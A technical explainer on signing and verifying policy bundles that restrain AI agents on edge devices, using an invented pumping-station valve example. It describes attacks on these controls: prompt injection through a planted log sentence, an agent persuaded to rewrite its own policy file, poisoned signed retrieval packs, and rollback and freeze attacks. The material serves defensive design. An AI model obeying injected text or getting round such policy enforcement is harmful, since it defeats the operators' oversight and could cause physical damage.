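# Signed policy bundles for AI agents on edge devices: verification, expiring capabilities and failing closed

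## What a policy bundle does and what threatens it on an edge device

A policy bundle is a versioned package containing machine-readable rules for what an AI agent may do and the data those rules need. Its publisher signs it, and the device checks the signature before loading the rules. Signing and checking matter most on edge devices, which are computers located where their data is produced or their actions take place, such as a robot's controller or a home hub. These devices often have a poor network connection and are within reach of strangers.

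Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *AgenTEE*, describe an agent as a language model plus a runtime, the ordinary software that keeps track of context, chooses a service, calls it and feeds the result into the model's next step. Most agents run in the cloud, but developers have begun to put the model and runtime on local hardware, which cuts delay and keeps personal data on the device. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, cite SwitchBot, which advertises a smart-home hub with local AI, and Home Assistant, a home-automation program that lets conversational agents operate its tools. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026) adds voice systems in cars and robots in which a model's decisions drive the motors.

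The example used from here on is invented. A small computer at a remote pumping station runs an agent that reads the sensors, sends reports and moves one valve. The station contacts its operator every six hours, and nobody supervises it in between. Bundle 41, now installed, lets the agent open the valve fully. The operator has since learned that opening it fully strains an old pipe downstream, so bundle 42, due at the next contact, caps the opening at 60 percent.

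### Why the rules sit outside the model

The operator could write the cap into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places ahead of every request. Developers train models to prioritize those instructions. But a model cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted input, as Abdollahi and colleagues point out, so it may follow a sentence planted in a maintenance log instead of the operator's.

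In announcing its Agent Control Specification, Microsoft complains that developers spread an agent's security over many places, including the prompt, the application's code and separate content filters, and that no single document sets out how to evaluate and enforce the rules. If the policy is in one file, the operator can read all of it, compare it with last month's version and replace it without changing the model. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) compares several kinds of update for edge AI and rates policy bundles well because they are only a few kilobytes in size, open to human audit, individually revocable and deliverable over any connection. Model weights run to gigabytes and are hard to audit. The ratings are the two researchers' judgement, but they seem hard to dispute.

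A separate policy file helps little if the agent can edit it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore keeps the policy and the keys on a different host from the agent, so that an agent under an attacker's control has no credentials to rewrite its rules. For most of the day, the pumping station has no second host to consult, so it has to separate the agent from the policy on a single machine, through separate accounts and processes or through hardware isolation. In AgenTEE, Abdollahi and colleagues ran agents in hardware-isolated virtual machines, which slowed them by less than 5.15 percent. They used a prototype board because nobody yet sold chips with the Arm extension their design needs.

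### Hashes, signatures, enforcement points and capabilities

A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the data produces a completely different hash, according to the *message digest* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A digital signature also identifies the publisher, who makes it with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature provides evidence of the data's origin and integrity but doesn't keep the data confidential. Anyone who intercepts bundle 42 can therefore read the valve limits.

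A bundle combines hashes and a signature in its manifest, a signed list of the bundle's files and their hashes. The manifest also includes a sequence number, an expiry time and the intended devices. If an attacker changes "60" to "100" in the rules file of bundle 42, the device recomputes the file's hash, finds that it doesn't match the manifest, and refuses the bundle. If the attacker also updates the hash in the manifest, the publisher's signature no longer matches the manifest. To get past both checks, the attacker needs either the publisher's private key or a way to add their own key to the device's trust store, which records the keys the device accepts, the keys it rejects and what each publisher may change.

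A policy bundle restrains the agent only if an enforcement point applies its rules. The enforcement point is a program outside the model through which every action must pass and which allows or denies it. NIST's *PEP* entry separates enforcing a decision from making it, which NIST assigns to a "policy decision point"; on a small device one program can do both. Builders have to add this program themselves. Microsoft notes that the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools, has no built-in step for evaluating policy before a call runs. Meyer and Larmanjat (2026), in *Disconnected but resilient*, recommend deterministic interlocks between model and tools, so that a robot arm that attempts a motion outside its safety envelope trips a breaker and drops to a safe state. Such a control limits the damage from a bad attempt, but they concede that it does little to make one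 less likely.

A requirement to check every action is hard to meet. Zhan and colleagues built a working home network in which agents sent commands over MQTT, a messaging protocol common among connected devices, and tried to abuse it. The message broker accepted commands with no sender, commands with a forged sender, replayed commands, and messages sent straight to safety-critical channels. On average, a command took about 117 milliseconds to reach a device and return a confirmation, while a motorised valve needs one to two seconds to move. That leaves enough time for an automated monitor to intervene, but not for a person. An enforcement point outside the command's path to the valve would miss the command entirely.

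A capability is narrower than a rule. A rule in bundle 42 permits valve openings up to 60 percent, while a capability gives this agent the right to move this valve. The agent can hold and present a capability but cannot make one. A lease is a capability that expires at a set time, such as six this evening, unless someone renews it. Revocation means ending a capability early, or withdrawing a key or a whole bundle.

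### What the connection allows

How soon a new rule or a revocation reaches a device depends on the device's connection. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis sort deployments by connectivity into five regimes, C0 to C4. They proposed this scheme in October 2026, and it is not an established standard. They do not work out revocation for each regime, but a revocation normally travels through the same channel as an update, so its delay can be inferred from the update delay.

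| Regime | Connection | How updates arrive | When a revocation takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Persistent broadband; the model runs wholly or partly in the cloud | Continuously, under the provider's management | Almost at once |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud within reach; the model runs locally, with the cloud as fallback | Frequent synchronisation | At the next synchronisation, usually soon |
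| C2, offline-capable | The device works offline and synchronises periodically | Scheduled windows | At the next window |
| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way link | Signed files over controlled channels or media, including one-way gateways | At the next approved transfer; a one-way link returns no confirmation |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical connection to outside networks | By hand, under a controlled procedure, with verification before activation | When somebody brings it |

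C0 and C1 may have identical connections and differ only in where the model runs. At both levels, the main danger is data theft over the network. At C3 and C4, an operator has more to fear from a tampered update, an infected memory stick, a disloyal employee or a hidden channel that leaks data.

The pumping station belongs in C2, where Feretzakis and Papaspyridis emphasize update integrity and limits on staleness. A staleness limit is hard to choose. In *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed mandates on agents, a revocation is a signed order sent to the enforcement points. An enforcement point fails closed, denying actions, once its revocation information is older than a configured bound. With a four-hour bound, the station's agent loses control of its valve for the last two hours of every six-hour cycle, even without an attack. A thirteen-hour bound lets the station keep working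 through one missed contact, but an attacker who jams the link just after a contact can keep a withdrawn permission in force for thirteen hours instead of six.

At C3 and C4, revocation may arrive too late to matter, so devices have to rely mostly on expiry instead. The *Security* page in the documentation for The Update Framework, a widely known design for protecting software updates, states the principle: "Trust should expire if it is not renewed."

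### The threats

*RFC 9124*, an internet standards document from January 2022, lists the threats to firmware updates on small connected devices. Nearly all of them also apply to policy bundles.

An attacker may change the bundle on its way to the station or on the station's disk, or impersonate the publisher by signing a new bundle with their own key. Signatures and hashes let the device detect both attacks, provided that its trust store is sound and it loads the same bytes it checked. RFC 9124 lists replacing the file between the check and its use as a separate threat.

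Old bundles are harder to deal with, because the signature on bundle 41 stays valid after bundle 42 replaces it. An attacker who kept a copy of bundle 41 can send it again, and if the device accepts it, the 60 percent cap disappears. This is a rollback attack, and a device can refuse the old bundle if it remembers the highest sequence number it has accepted. RFC 9124 and The Update Framework's *Overview* both describe a variant that this check doesn't stop. If the station has been offline for months with bundle 41 while the operator has moved on to bundle 45, an attacker can deliver bundle 42. It passes the check because it is newer than bundle 41, and the station has no way of knowing that bundles 43 to 45 exist.

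In a freeze attack, the attacker blocks new bundles without sending anything false. If bundle 42 is blocked, the station keeps opening its valve fully under rules that were correct last week. The station can't easily tell a jammed link from a storm outage. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that sequence numbers cannot reveal that a newer bundle is being withheld. Bundles therefore also carry an expiry time.

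To enforce expiry, the device needs a trustworthy clock. RFC 9124 warns that a device with a flawed time source can accept an old update or an old signing key as new. An attacker can also push the station's clock forward a year, which makes every legitimate bundle look expired and causes a device that fails closed to stop.

Anyone who steals the publisher's key can do whatever the publisher can. The publisher can store the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without releasing the key, but if the module takes requests from a networked server, whoever controls the server can have anything signed. According to RFC 9124, once an attacker has compromised the trusted party, "the possibilities for defense are limited."

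A harmful bundle can have a valid signature even if nobody has stolen the signing key. An attacker can alter the rules on the author's computer before they are signed, or an engineer can type 90 instead of 60. The signature identifies the publisher, not whether the rules are good. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis gave a small computer a poisoned package of reference documents with a valid signature, and the package passed every check.

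Published threat models differ on whether they include physical access. RFC 9124 puts it out of scope, and Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks on their hardware. Zhan and colleagues include it, with a stolen phone and a USB debugging port as examples. A threat model for a padlocked pump house should include it, because someone with a screwdriver can remove the storage card, rewrite the trust store, reset the stored sequence number and put the card back. That person could also turn the valve by hand, which limits how much it is worth spending to stop them. The same limit does not apply to remote attacks. Zhan and colleagues cite the breach of DJI's Romo vacuum cleaners in February 2026, in which compromised credentials gave control of about 7,000 machines.

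### A policy file that anyone could replace

Signing policy files is not yet common practice. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source project for checking agents' tool calls against policy. *ADR 0029* (2026), a design record from that project, states that "A file on disk that parses as valid YAML is loaded." (YAML is a plain-text format for settings.) The loader did not check the file's signature, publisher or hash. Anyone able to write to the policy directory or tamper with a download could silently change the rules for every agent in the deployment. An agent with a tool for writing files could also do this if someone persuaded it to.

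The record is dated 29 May 2026 and has the status "proposed". Its remedy is a signed bundle format and a trust store that starts empty, so nothing loads until the operator names a publisher. The trust store itself, however, is an unsigned file. Microsoft relies on the operating system or the deployment process to protect it, and leaves signing it to later work. The loader logs the file's hash at every start so that tampering leaves a trace. *The OCUDU dApp Platform* (2026), a runtime for add-on programs in mobile-network base stations, has much the same gap. Vendors sign their packages, but only file permissions and a minimum version number protect the file that lists the trusted keys and revocations.

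Some gap of this sort is unavoidable, since a chain of signatures has to end in something the device trusts without a signature. Where the chain ends matters, because file permissions give tolerable protection in a locked data centre but none once the storage card is in someone else's laptop. Meyer and Larmanjat suggest anchoring an agent's identity in a security chip that validates the operating system and the agent's software before the device boots. The trust store could use the same anchor.

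The life of a bundle, from the publisher's desk to the valve, runs through these stages:

1. The publisher writes, tests and signs the bundle.
2. The device verifies it, and refuses it if it is out of date.
3. The device puts it in place of the installed bundle.
4. The enforcement point applies it to each action.
5. The operator grants capabilities that expire, and withdraws some of them early.
6. If the device can no longer confirm the policy's integrity, it halts in a safe state or carries on within limits that the operator set beforehand.

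## Building and signing the bundle

Bundle 42 begins as an engineer's one-sentence instruction never to open the valve beyond 60 percent. The publisher turns the instruction into a rule, tests it, lists the bundle's files in a manifest and signs the manifest. Because the signature comes last, it also covers any mistakes left from the earlier steps.

### Writing and testing the rules

Publishers usually write rules in a policy language, which a program called a policy engine evaluates for each request. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used open-source engine, has a language called Rego. In Rego, the station's rule could look like this:

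```
package station.valve

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "open_valve"
    input.percent >= 0
    input.percent <= data.limits.max_percent
}
```

The `default` line refuses any request that the rule below it doesn't permit. The limit of 60 is in a separate data file, so changing it doesn't require editing the policy logic.

A language model can draft the policy, but the draft needs close checking. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, gave 372 access rules in plain English to Anthropic's Claude and asked for Rego in a single prompt. It returned code for 77 of them, all of which compiled. Of these, 57 also passed a style checker and two tests, one with a request the rule should allow and one with a request it should refuse. Only three of eight rules meant to forbid something came out with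 a working prohibition, and two of five that limited people to their own records kept the limit. These are small samples, but a compiler catches none of these errors. Often the model set the default to "not allowed" and wrote no active prohibition. Such a file blocks everything on its own, but if another file in the bundle allows the action, nothing overrides that permission.

The share of the 372 rules that passed every check rose from 15.3 to 50.3 percent when the model first filled in a fixed form (who, what action, on what, under which condition) and then received error messages to correct its code. With both steps, seven of the eight prohibitions worked. But the software derived its tests from the same form as the code, so if the model misread a rule when filling in the form, both could be wrong. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate the two for this reason. The pumping station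 has the same problem if the engineer types 90 instead of 60, because a test generated from the rules will also use 90 as the limit. Somebody has to write the tests from the original requirement, so that 60 passes, while 61, 100 and a request with no percentage all fail.

Tests only sample the possible requests. *AutoCedar* (2026) uses Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, partly because tools can compare Cedar policies symbolically, covering every possible request at once. The publisher could use such a tool to check that bundle 42 permits nothing that bundle 41 refused. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes a two-part check for machine-written Cedar rules. A deterministic program looks for syntax errors, undeclared terms and contradictions, and then a language model judges whether the rules match the intended meaning. A limit of 90 would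 pass the deterministic part because it contains none of these errors.

The publisher should run the tests on the packaged bundle as well as on the source files, because the `opa build` command can rewrite rules to make them faster, according to Open Policy Agent's *CLI Reference*. The command can also check the rules against the functions available in a particular engine version, which matters when the station runs an older engine than the engineer's laptop.

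### Why review has to come before the signature

No later check tests whether the content is right. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis showed how much damage this can do with a poisoned "knowledge pack" that passed every check on their device, a Raspberry Pi 5. The device answered questions from a signed pack of 950 encyclopedia passages. For each question, a search step picked the three closest passages, and a small language model answered from them. To poison the pack, the researchers took 30 questions that the model had answered correctly and wrote five short passages for each, restating the question and asserting a wrong answer. They then signed the enlarged pack with the publisher's real key.

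Correct answers fell from 30 to 0. The model gave the planted answer 14 times, declined to answer 15 times and gave some other answer once. Further checks on the answers hardly helped. Thirteen of the 14 planted answers passed a test of whether the retrieved passages supported them, because the planted passages did.

The numbers for these knowledge packs don't transfer to policy bundles, because they depend on how the search ranks passages, and the attack added 150 passages to a fairly small collection. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis concede that a curator might spot their template-written text more easily than carefully optimised text. But a signature check can't distinguish good content from bad in a policy bundle either.

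A bad policy would take effect more reliably than a bad passage. An engine given a limit of 90 applies it every time, whereas the model declined to answer half of the poisoned questions. A bad policy is also easier to catch, because a person can read the station's rules in a minute and a tool can check whether they ever permit more than 60, while no tool can establish that every passage in an encyclopedia is true.

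### Two manifest formats compared

After the rules pass review, the publisher packs the files and lists their hashes. OPA's signing command writes the list to `.signatures.json` as a JSON Web Token, a standard format for signed text. In Microsoft's proposed design, ADR 0029, the list is part of `manifest.json`, and the signature is in a separate file beside it.

| | Open Policy Agent | Microsoft's ADR 0029 |
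|---|---|---|
| Signature | One per bundle; RSA with SHA-256 by default | One per bundle; always Ed25519 |
| File list | Name, hash and hash algorithm of each file | Path and SHA-256 hash of each file |
| What the hash covers | Raw bytes, except that OPA parses and reorders JSON and YAML files first | Raw bytes of every file |
| Publisher | Optional; OPA ignores it when verifying | Required, together with a bundle name |
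| Version | Optional free text, in a separate `.manifest` file | Required three-part version number |
| Creation time | Optional; OPA ignores it when verifying | Required |
| Expiry | None | None; the trust store sets a maximum age, 365 days by default |
| Sequence number | None | None; the trust store sets a minimum version |
| Intended devices | None; an optional `scope` must match a value set on the device | None |
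| Engine version | Version of the Rego language only | Minimum toolkit version |
| Dependencies | None | Exact hash of every other bundle it needs |

Neither format has an expiry time or a sequence number in what the publisher signs. According to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, an OPA bundle's `.manifest` file may hold arbitrary metadata, which the rules can read, and the signature covers that file too. A rule could therefore refuse everything after an expiry date in the metadata. Rollback can't be prevented this way, because the rules in bundle 41 have no information about bundle 42. A program outside the bundle has to store the highest number so far, and OPA's revision field may not provide a usable number, since it can be a Git commit hash, which has no order.

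ADR 0029 puts the limits in the device's trust store instead, and the publisher cannot sign a permission that lasts only a week. With the default settings, the age limit alone would let the station accept bundle 41 for a year. To stop it sooner, the operator has to raise the minimum version, revoke the bundle's hash or change the device's lockfile, which pins the exact bundle to load.

Microsoft's ADR 0029 is stricter about dependencies. A bundle may build on other bundles, but it must identify each one by its exact hash, not by a version range. If bundle 42 could depend on "safety-limits 2.0 or later", whoever publishes the safety limits could change what bundle 42 permits after the operator had signed it. With exact hashes, one signature fixes the contents of the bundle and all its dependencies. But correcting a shared bundle means rebuilding and re-signing everything that uses it.

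OPA also cannot sign its "delta bundles", which contain only changes to data. This matters on slow connections, because the valve limit is data and an operator changing it from 60 to 55 would be tempted to send only the change. A full policy bundle takes only a few kilobytes, so the station should always get the full signed version.

agentkernel, a small open-source project that isolates AI coding agents in virtual machines, shows that the missing fields are easy to add. Its signature covers the policy text, a rising version number and an optional expiry time, although the format doesn't name the intended devices.

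### A manifest for bundle 42

An invented manifest for the pumping station, with shortened hashes, might read:

```json
{
  "format": 1,
  "publisher": "river-water",
  "name": "valve-policy",
  "sequence": 42,
  "created_at": "2026-12-07T06:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-14T06:00:00Z",
  "devices": ["station-17"],
  "engine_min_version": "1.4.0",
  "key_id": "bundle-key-3",
  "files": {
    "valve.rego": "sha256:6b1f...",
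    "limits/data.json": "sha256:e09a..."
  }
}
```

| Field | Attack or mistake it answers |
|---|---|
| `files` | Changing 60 to 100 after the publisher has signed |
| `sequence` | Rollback: sending bundle 41 again |
| `expires_at` | Freeze: withholding bundle 43 for more than a week |
| `devices` | Sending station 17 a bundle signed for a station with stronger pipes |
| `engine_min_version` | Loading the rules into an old engine that misreads them |
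| `publisher` and `name` | Passing off a bundle signed for another purpose |
| `key_id` | Using a key that the operator has withdrawn |

The device needs a separate counter for each bundle name. Suppose the operator also signs an alarm policy that has reached number 900. If the station kept one counter for everything, an attacker could deliver the alarm policy and make bundle 43 look out of date. The minimum engine version mostly guards against accidents, and an engine too old to recognise the field will ignore it. When a new field is essential, the publisher should also raise the format number so that older engines refuse the file.

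Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added similar fields to their knowledge packs. Of nine packs that the device should have refused, checking only the signature and hashes let six through, while also checking the extra fields stopped all nine. They note that RFC 9124 requires a rising sequence number but makes an expiry time optional. An edge device needs both if an attacker can disconnect it from the network.

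### One byte form

A signature covers the manifest's exact bytes, so if a program reorders the fields or adds a space, the hash changes and the signature fails even though the meaning is the same. The publisher and the device therefore need a canonical form, a single agreed way to write the manifest as bytes. ADR 0029 uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, an internet specification that fixes the field order, spacing and number format.

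If the signing tool and the device hash a file differently, the device rejects good bundles. A user, CristianJena (2022), reported that OPA would not load a bundle that its own tool had signed. The verifier sorted the fields of the `.manifest` file before hashing it, and the signing tool did not. OPA keeps its existing bundle when verification fails, so a station with this bug would have rejected the 60 percent cap and kept opening the valve fully.

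A canonical form that treats too many things as equal is worse, because it lets an attacker change signed text. Computers can store an accented letter as one character or as a plain letter followed by an accent. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, says that if the canonical form for signed release metadata merges these two spellings, someone who holds two lesser signing keys but not the main one can serve text that differs from what the publisher signed.

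Leaving JSON out of the signed data doesn't remove the problem. agentkernel joins the version number, the expiry time and the policy text end to end, with no separators, and signs the result. An attacker could empty the expiry field and move its text to the start of the policy without changing the signed bytes. The bundle would then have a valid signature and no expiry. The attack probably fails, but only because Cedar's parser would presumably reject a policy that begins with a date.

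*The OCUDU dApp Platform* also signs a combination, the manifest followed by the sequence number, but adds a label stating the signature's purpose, so that nobody can reuse a signature made for something else. The simplest approach is probably to sign the manifest file exactly as stored and parse it only after verifying the signature.

### Who holds which key

With a one-week expiry, somebody has to sign a fresh bundle every week even if no rule has changed, so the key for signing bundles has to be within easy reach. The operator rarely needs the key that determines which other keys the station trusts, so that key can stay in a bank vault.

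The Update Framework (TUF) builds on this difference by giving separate keys to separate roles. Uptane, a version of TUF for vehicles, defines the root role as the signer of the list that distributes and revokes every role's keys, including its own. Other keys sign the content. In TUF, the targets role's signature covers the files, and the snapshot role's signature covers which versions belong together, so an attacker can't combine old and new parts. The timestamp role's signature covers what is current.

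Linux Pro Magazine's *Software updates and TUF* suggests keeping the root key on a cheap laptop with its network connections disabled. A TUF server specification from Nmap, a network-scanning project, accepts an online key for timestamps but advises that no single failure should expose both the targets key and the release key, which rules out keeping both on one build server.

TUF also allows a threshold of signatures. For example, three of the operator's engineers might each hold a key, and the station would accept a bundle only if two of them had signed it. According to The Update Framework, an attacker with fewer keys than the threshold cannot compromise the devices. The operator can also lose one key and still sign bundles with the other two. However, urgent changes need two signatures as well, so if the pipe leaks at night, the operator may have to wake two people to tighten a limit.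 OPA and ADR 0029 both provide for a single signature per bundle, so neither supports thresholds directly.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) says that thresholds, separate roles and key rotation let TUF survive a stolen key, but notes that TUF assumes a single trusted repository. That suits a station with one operator. If the valve's manufacturer also publishes rules for it, the station has to know which publisher may change what. ADR 0029 lists these permissions for each publisher in the trust store. Its loader examines the rules themselves to determine what a bundle changes, and ignores the author's description.

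A hardware security module keeps a thief from copying the key, but it still signs whatever a compromised server sends it. The signing chip in *Governable AI* (2025) only generates key pairs, exports the public key and signs hashes, so it never receives the rules themselves. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) describes the same weakness where an AI agent requests the signatures. The signing service should therefore record the hash that the reviewers approved and forward only that hash to the chip. OPA's signing command reads the private key from an ordinary file by default, but a plugin can have an external key service sign instead. Microsoft lists hardware-backed signing as future work.

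To replace a signing key under ADR 0029, the operator adds the new key to the trust store and keeps the old one until the maximum bundle age has passed, so bundles signed with the old key keep working. A stolen key has to be replaced faster, but *The OCUDU dApp Platform* notes that revoking a key invalidates every signature it ever made, including those on good bundles. If the operator revokes the key behind bundle 42 before a replacement bundle arrives, the station has no valid policy. It is better to send the revocation and the same rules, signed with a new key, in one contact.

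ADR 0029 also lets the operator name a recovery key for each publisher, which can sign revocations if the publisher's signing key is stolen. A revocation signed only by an already revoked key doesn't count. The recovery key should be kept offline, apart from the signing key, because a thief who takes both can also revoke the publisher's good bundles.

### Algorithms for a device that stays in service ten years

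A pump controller installed in 2026 may still be running in 2040, and its public keys and verification code may be much harder to replace than its rules. MD5 and SHA-1 are already poor choices, though Open Policy Agent (OPA) still lists them as supported hash algorithms. Attackers can construct two different files with the same hash under either one, so a dishonest author could submit a harmless file for review and later substitute a harmful one. The signing command uses SHA-256, according to Open Policy Agent's *opa-sign*, and a publisher has no reason to change that. OPA also accepts HMAC, which uses the same secret to sign and verify. Each station would then have to store the signing secret, and anyone who took a station's storage card could sign bundles for every station that shared the secret.

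A more distant risk is that a large enough quantum computer could work out an RSA or Ed25519 private key from the public one. An attacker gains little by recording signed bundles today, since they will have expired by then. The keys at risk are those the station still trusts when such a machine exists. The root key matters most, because anyone who can forge its signature can replace all the other keys.

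NIST has standardised a replacement called ML-DSA, whose signatures take up a few kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for Ed25519. That size is acceptable for a bundle sent once a week. *Governing AI Agents at Runtime*, a talk about Microsoft's toolkit, lists both ML-DSA and Ed25519 for agents' identities, but ADR 0029 permits only Ed25519 for bundles. For a long-lived device, the operator should at least make sure a signed update can install a new algorithm while the old one is still secure. A root key that supports ML-DSA from the start would be safer.

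*TALUS* (2026) describes a threshold version of ML-DSA, in which several people hold shares of one key and together produce a single ordinary signature, so the device needs no new code. A threshold of two requires at least three holders. Each key can produce roughly 8,000 to 16,000 signatures. An operator who signed a separate weekly bundle for each of 100 stations would use up 8,000 in about eighteen months, while one weekly bundle naming all 100 stations would use 52 a year. An earlier version of the scheme had two flaws that allowed attackers to recover the key. Until the scheme has had more scrutiny, a manifest format that accepts two separate ML-DSA signatures is the more cautious choice, though it makes the bundle slightly larger.

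## Verifying a bundle before it is loaded

Bundle 42 reaches the pumping station as one archive file. Anyone between the publisher and the station could have altered that file or written a new one, so the station treats it as untrusted until it has passed ten checks:

| Order | Check | What has to hold for bundle 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe reading | The archive is small and contains only ordinary files that the manifest lists |
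| 2 | Publisher | The trust store has an entry for `river-water` |
| 3 | Revocation | The operator has withdrawn neither this bundle nor `bundle-key-3` |
| 4 | Signature | The manifest's signature verifies with `bundle-key-3` |
| 5 | File hashes | `valve.rego` and `limits/data.json` match the manifest |
| 6 | Permitted scope | `river-water` may publish `valve-policy`, and the manifest names station 17 |
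| 7 | Sequence number | 42 is higher than the stored number, 41 |
| 8 | Expiry | The station's clock reads earlier than 06:00 on 14 December |
| 9 | Compatibility | The policy engine is version 1.4.0 or later |
| 10 | Parsing | The rules parse, and they change only what `river-water` may change |

### Why the order matters

A bundle has to pass all ten checks, so their order can affect the result only because real verifiers have bugs and side effects.

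The station parses the rules last, after it has checked the signature. A policy parser is a large program that handles nested structures and patterns, and large parsers tend to have exploitable bugs. If the station parsed the rules first, anyone who could send it a file could try to exploit those bugs. Checking the signature first means an attacker needs a signature from a trusted key before they can try.

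The station must read the publisher's name and key identifier from the manifest before it verifies the signature, because it uses them to choose the key. Both are unverified at that point, but a false value does no harm because the key it selects will not verify the signature. The manifest reader can also be much simpler than a policy parser.

Side effects during verification are a bigger danger. If the station saved each sequence number as soon as it read the manifest, an attacker could send an unsigned bundle numbered 9999. The station would reject that bundle but would then refuse every real bundle from 43 to 9999. It should therefore save nothing until the whole bundle has passed verification. Error messages can also mislead the operator. If a forged bundle with an old date produces the message "expired", the operator will probably send a fresh bundle instead of looking for an intruder.

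### The 17 steps of ADR 0029

Microsoft's ADR 0029 sets out a longer version of this sequence. If any step fails, the load stops, and the loader has no mode that warns and continues. *Threat Model*, the security documentation for a system that checks agents' tool calls, describes a runtime that also never activates a release whose signature fails verification.

| Step | What the loader does |
|---|---|
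| 1 | Fetches the archive and records exactly what it fetched, such as a Git commit |
| 2 | Scans the archive and holds its files in memory |
| 3 | Hashes the manifest to get the bundle's content hash |
| 4 | Looks up the publisher in the trust store |
| 5 | Checks the content hash and the key against the operator's own revocations |
| 6 | Fetches the publisher's keys from the publisher's website |
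| 7 | Verifies the signature with a key whose fingerprint is in the trust store |
| 8 | Compares each file with its hash in the manifest |
| 9 | Parses the rules and works out what they affect |
| 10 | Compares the result with the publisher's permissions, and checks the bundle's version and age |
| 11 | Looks for the bundle, and for any revocation of it, in a transparency log |
| 12 | Verifies evidence of how the publisher built the bundle, if the operator requires it |
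| 13 | Compares the content hash with the lockfile |
| 14 | Repeats the process for every bundle that this one depends on |
| 15 | Merges the rules of all the bundles |
| 16 | Writes an audit record |
| 17 | Returns the parsed rules to the runtime |

Step 6 is awkward for a station that is offline most of the day, because by default the loader would need a cached copy of the publisher's keys whenever the station restarted between contacts. Microsoft also accepts a publisher identifier that contains the public key itself, which would suit the station better. In either case, an attacker who takes over the publisher's website does not gain a trusted key, because step 7 accepts only fingerprints that the operator has already listed.

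The transparency log in step 11 is an append-only list of published bundles. Someone who stole the publisher's key would have to add a forged bundle to the log, where the publisher could notice it. The log must also reject a second bundle with the same publisher, name and version but different contents. Devices can check the log offline using a stored proof that the entry was in the log when the log's operator signed a particular checkpoint. That proof does not cover revocations posted after the checkpoint.

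Step 11 also closes a loophole in the age limit. A bundle falsely dated 2030 would look new for years, so the loader refuses any bundle whose log entry is older than its stated creation date. An operator who turns off the log requirement loses this protection too.

Microsoft parses the rules rather early compared with the ten checks above. An outdated bundle reaches the parser in step 9 before step 10 rejects it. The exposure is small because only bundles with a trusted signature reach the parser. But if a publisher once signed a bundle that crashes the parser, an attacker could keep using it to crash the parser even after the operator raised the minimum version. The version and age checks need only the manifest, so an implementer can move them ahead of step 9 without any drawback.

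Every manifest gives a minimum toolkit version, but none of the 17 steps compares it with the installed version. That comparison should also happen before parsing, since an old parser may misread new rules.

The merge in step 15 keeps every prohibition from every bundle and considers permissions only afterwards. If the valve's manufacturer publishes a second bundle for the station, that bundle cannot lift the operator's prohibitions. But only the default refusal enforces the 60 percent cap, so no prohibition would block a manufacturer's rule permitting 100 percent. The operator should either explicitly prohibit anything above 60 percent or deny the manufacturer the right to publish permissions.

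Taken literally, the rule that any failure stops the load also covers a failure to write the audit record. A station with a full storage card would then refuse a valid bundle, so the operator should reserve space for the record.

Microsoft designed the pipeline so that its result depends only on the bundle, the trust store and the lockfile. The publisher can therefore run the same code in its build system, with copies of the station's files, and see immediately that the station would reject bundle 42. Otherwise the publisher might not find out until the next contact, six hours later.

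### Reading the archive safely

An ADR 0029 bundle is a tar archive, a format in which each entry has a path, a type and some contents. An archive can do damage while a program is unpacking it, before any signature check. The loader therefore rejects certain entries before it writes anything to disk:

| Rejected entry | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Absolute path, `..`, backslash or drive letter | Write outside the bundle's own directory, perhaps over the trust store |
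| Symbolic or hard link | Redirect a later read or write to another file |
| Device or named pipe | Make the reader hang |
| Sparse file | Occupy a few bytes in the archive and gigabytes on disk |
| Second entry with the same path | Let the verifier hash one copy while the engine loads the other |
| File that the manifest does not list | Bring in rules that nobody signed |

The loader refuses a bundle that contains a file not listed in the manifest. An attacker without a key can add `extra.yaml` to a genuine archive without invalidating the manifest, its signature or any of the listed hashes. An engine that loads every rule file in the directory would then load the attacker's file too. The loader also refuses a bundle that is missing a listed file, since an attacker could otherwise delete the file that contains the prohibitions.

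Implementers will need a few exceptions to the hash check. A manifest cannot contain its own hash or the hash of a log proof issued after the manifest is final, and Microsoft's format allows such proofs in the archive. The loader can exempt these files by exact name, provided it never reads rules from them.

By default, a bundle may contain at most 256 files, with a limit of 2 MiB per file and 10 MiB in total. Bundle 42 takes up only a few kilobytes, so the station's operator could lower the total limit to 100 KiB. The loader has to apply the size limits while it reads, because hashing an enormous file would already do the harm the limits are meant to prevent.

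After the signature check, even bundles from fully trusted publishers must stay within other limits: 1,024 rules per policy, 1,024 characters per search pattern and four levels of dependencies. The loader must also use a pattern-matching engine that won't run for too long on a badly written pattern. Microsoft sets these requirements because a validly signed bundle can still exhaust the resources of the program that evaluates it.

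### Working out the scope from the rules

ADR 0029's loader ignores the author's declaration of what a bundle affects, so it has to determine this from the parsed rules. It uses six categories: prohibitions, permissions, outbound network traffic, cost controls, content filters and requirements for human approval. It then compares the result with what the trust store allows that publisher to affect.

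In Microsoft's sample trust store, a community publisher may add permissions and content filters but may not change prohibitions, outbound traffic rules or cost controls. If a bundle from that publisher declares only a content filter but also contains a rule on outbound traffic, the loader rejects it.

The loader also rejects any section it doesn't recognise, unless the operator has made an exception. Otherwise a publisher could hide a rule in a section that the loader skips but the engine applies. This means somebody has to update the loader before anyone can use a new kind of rule.

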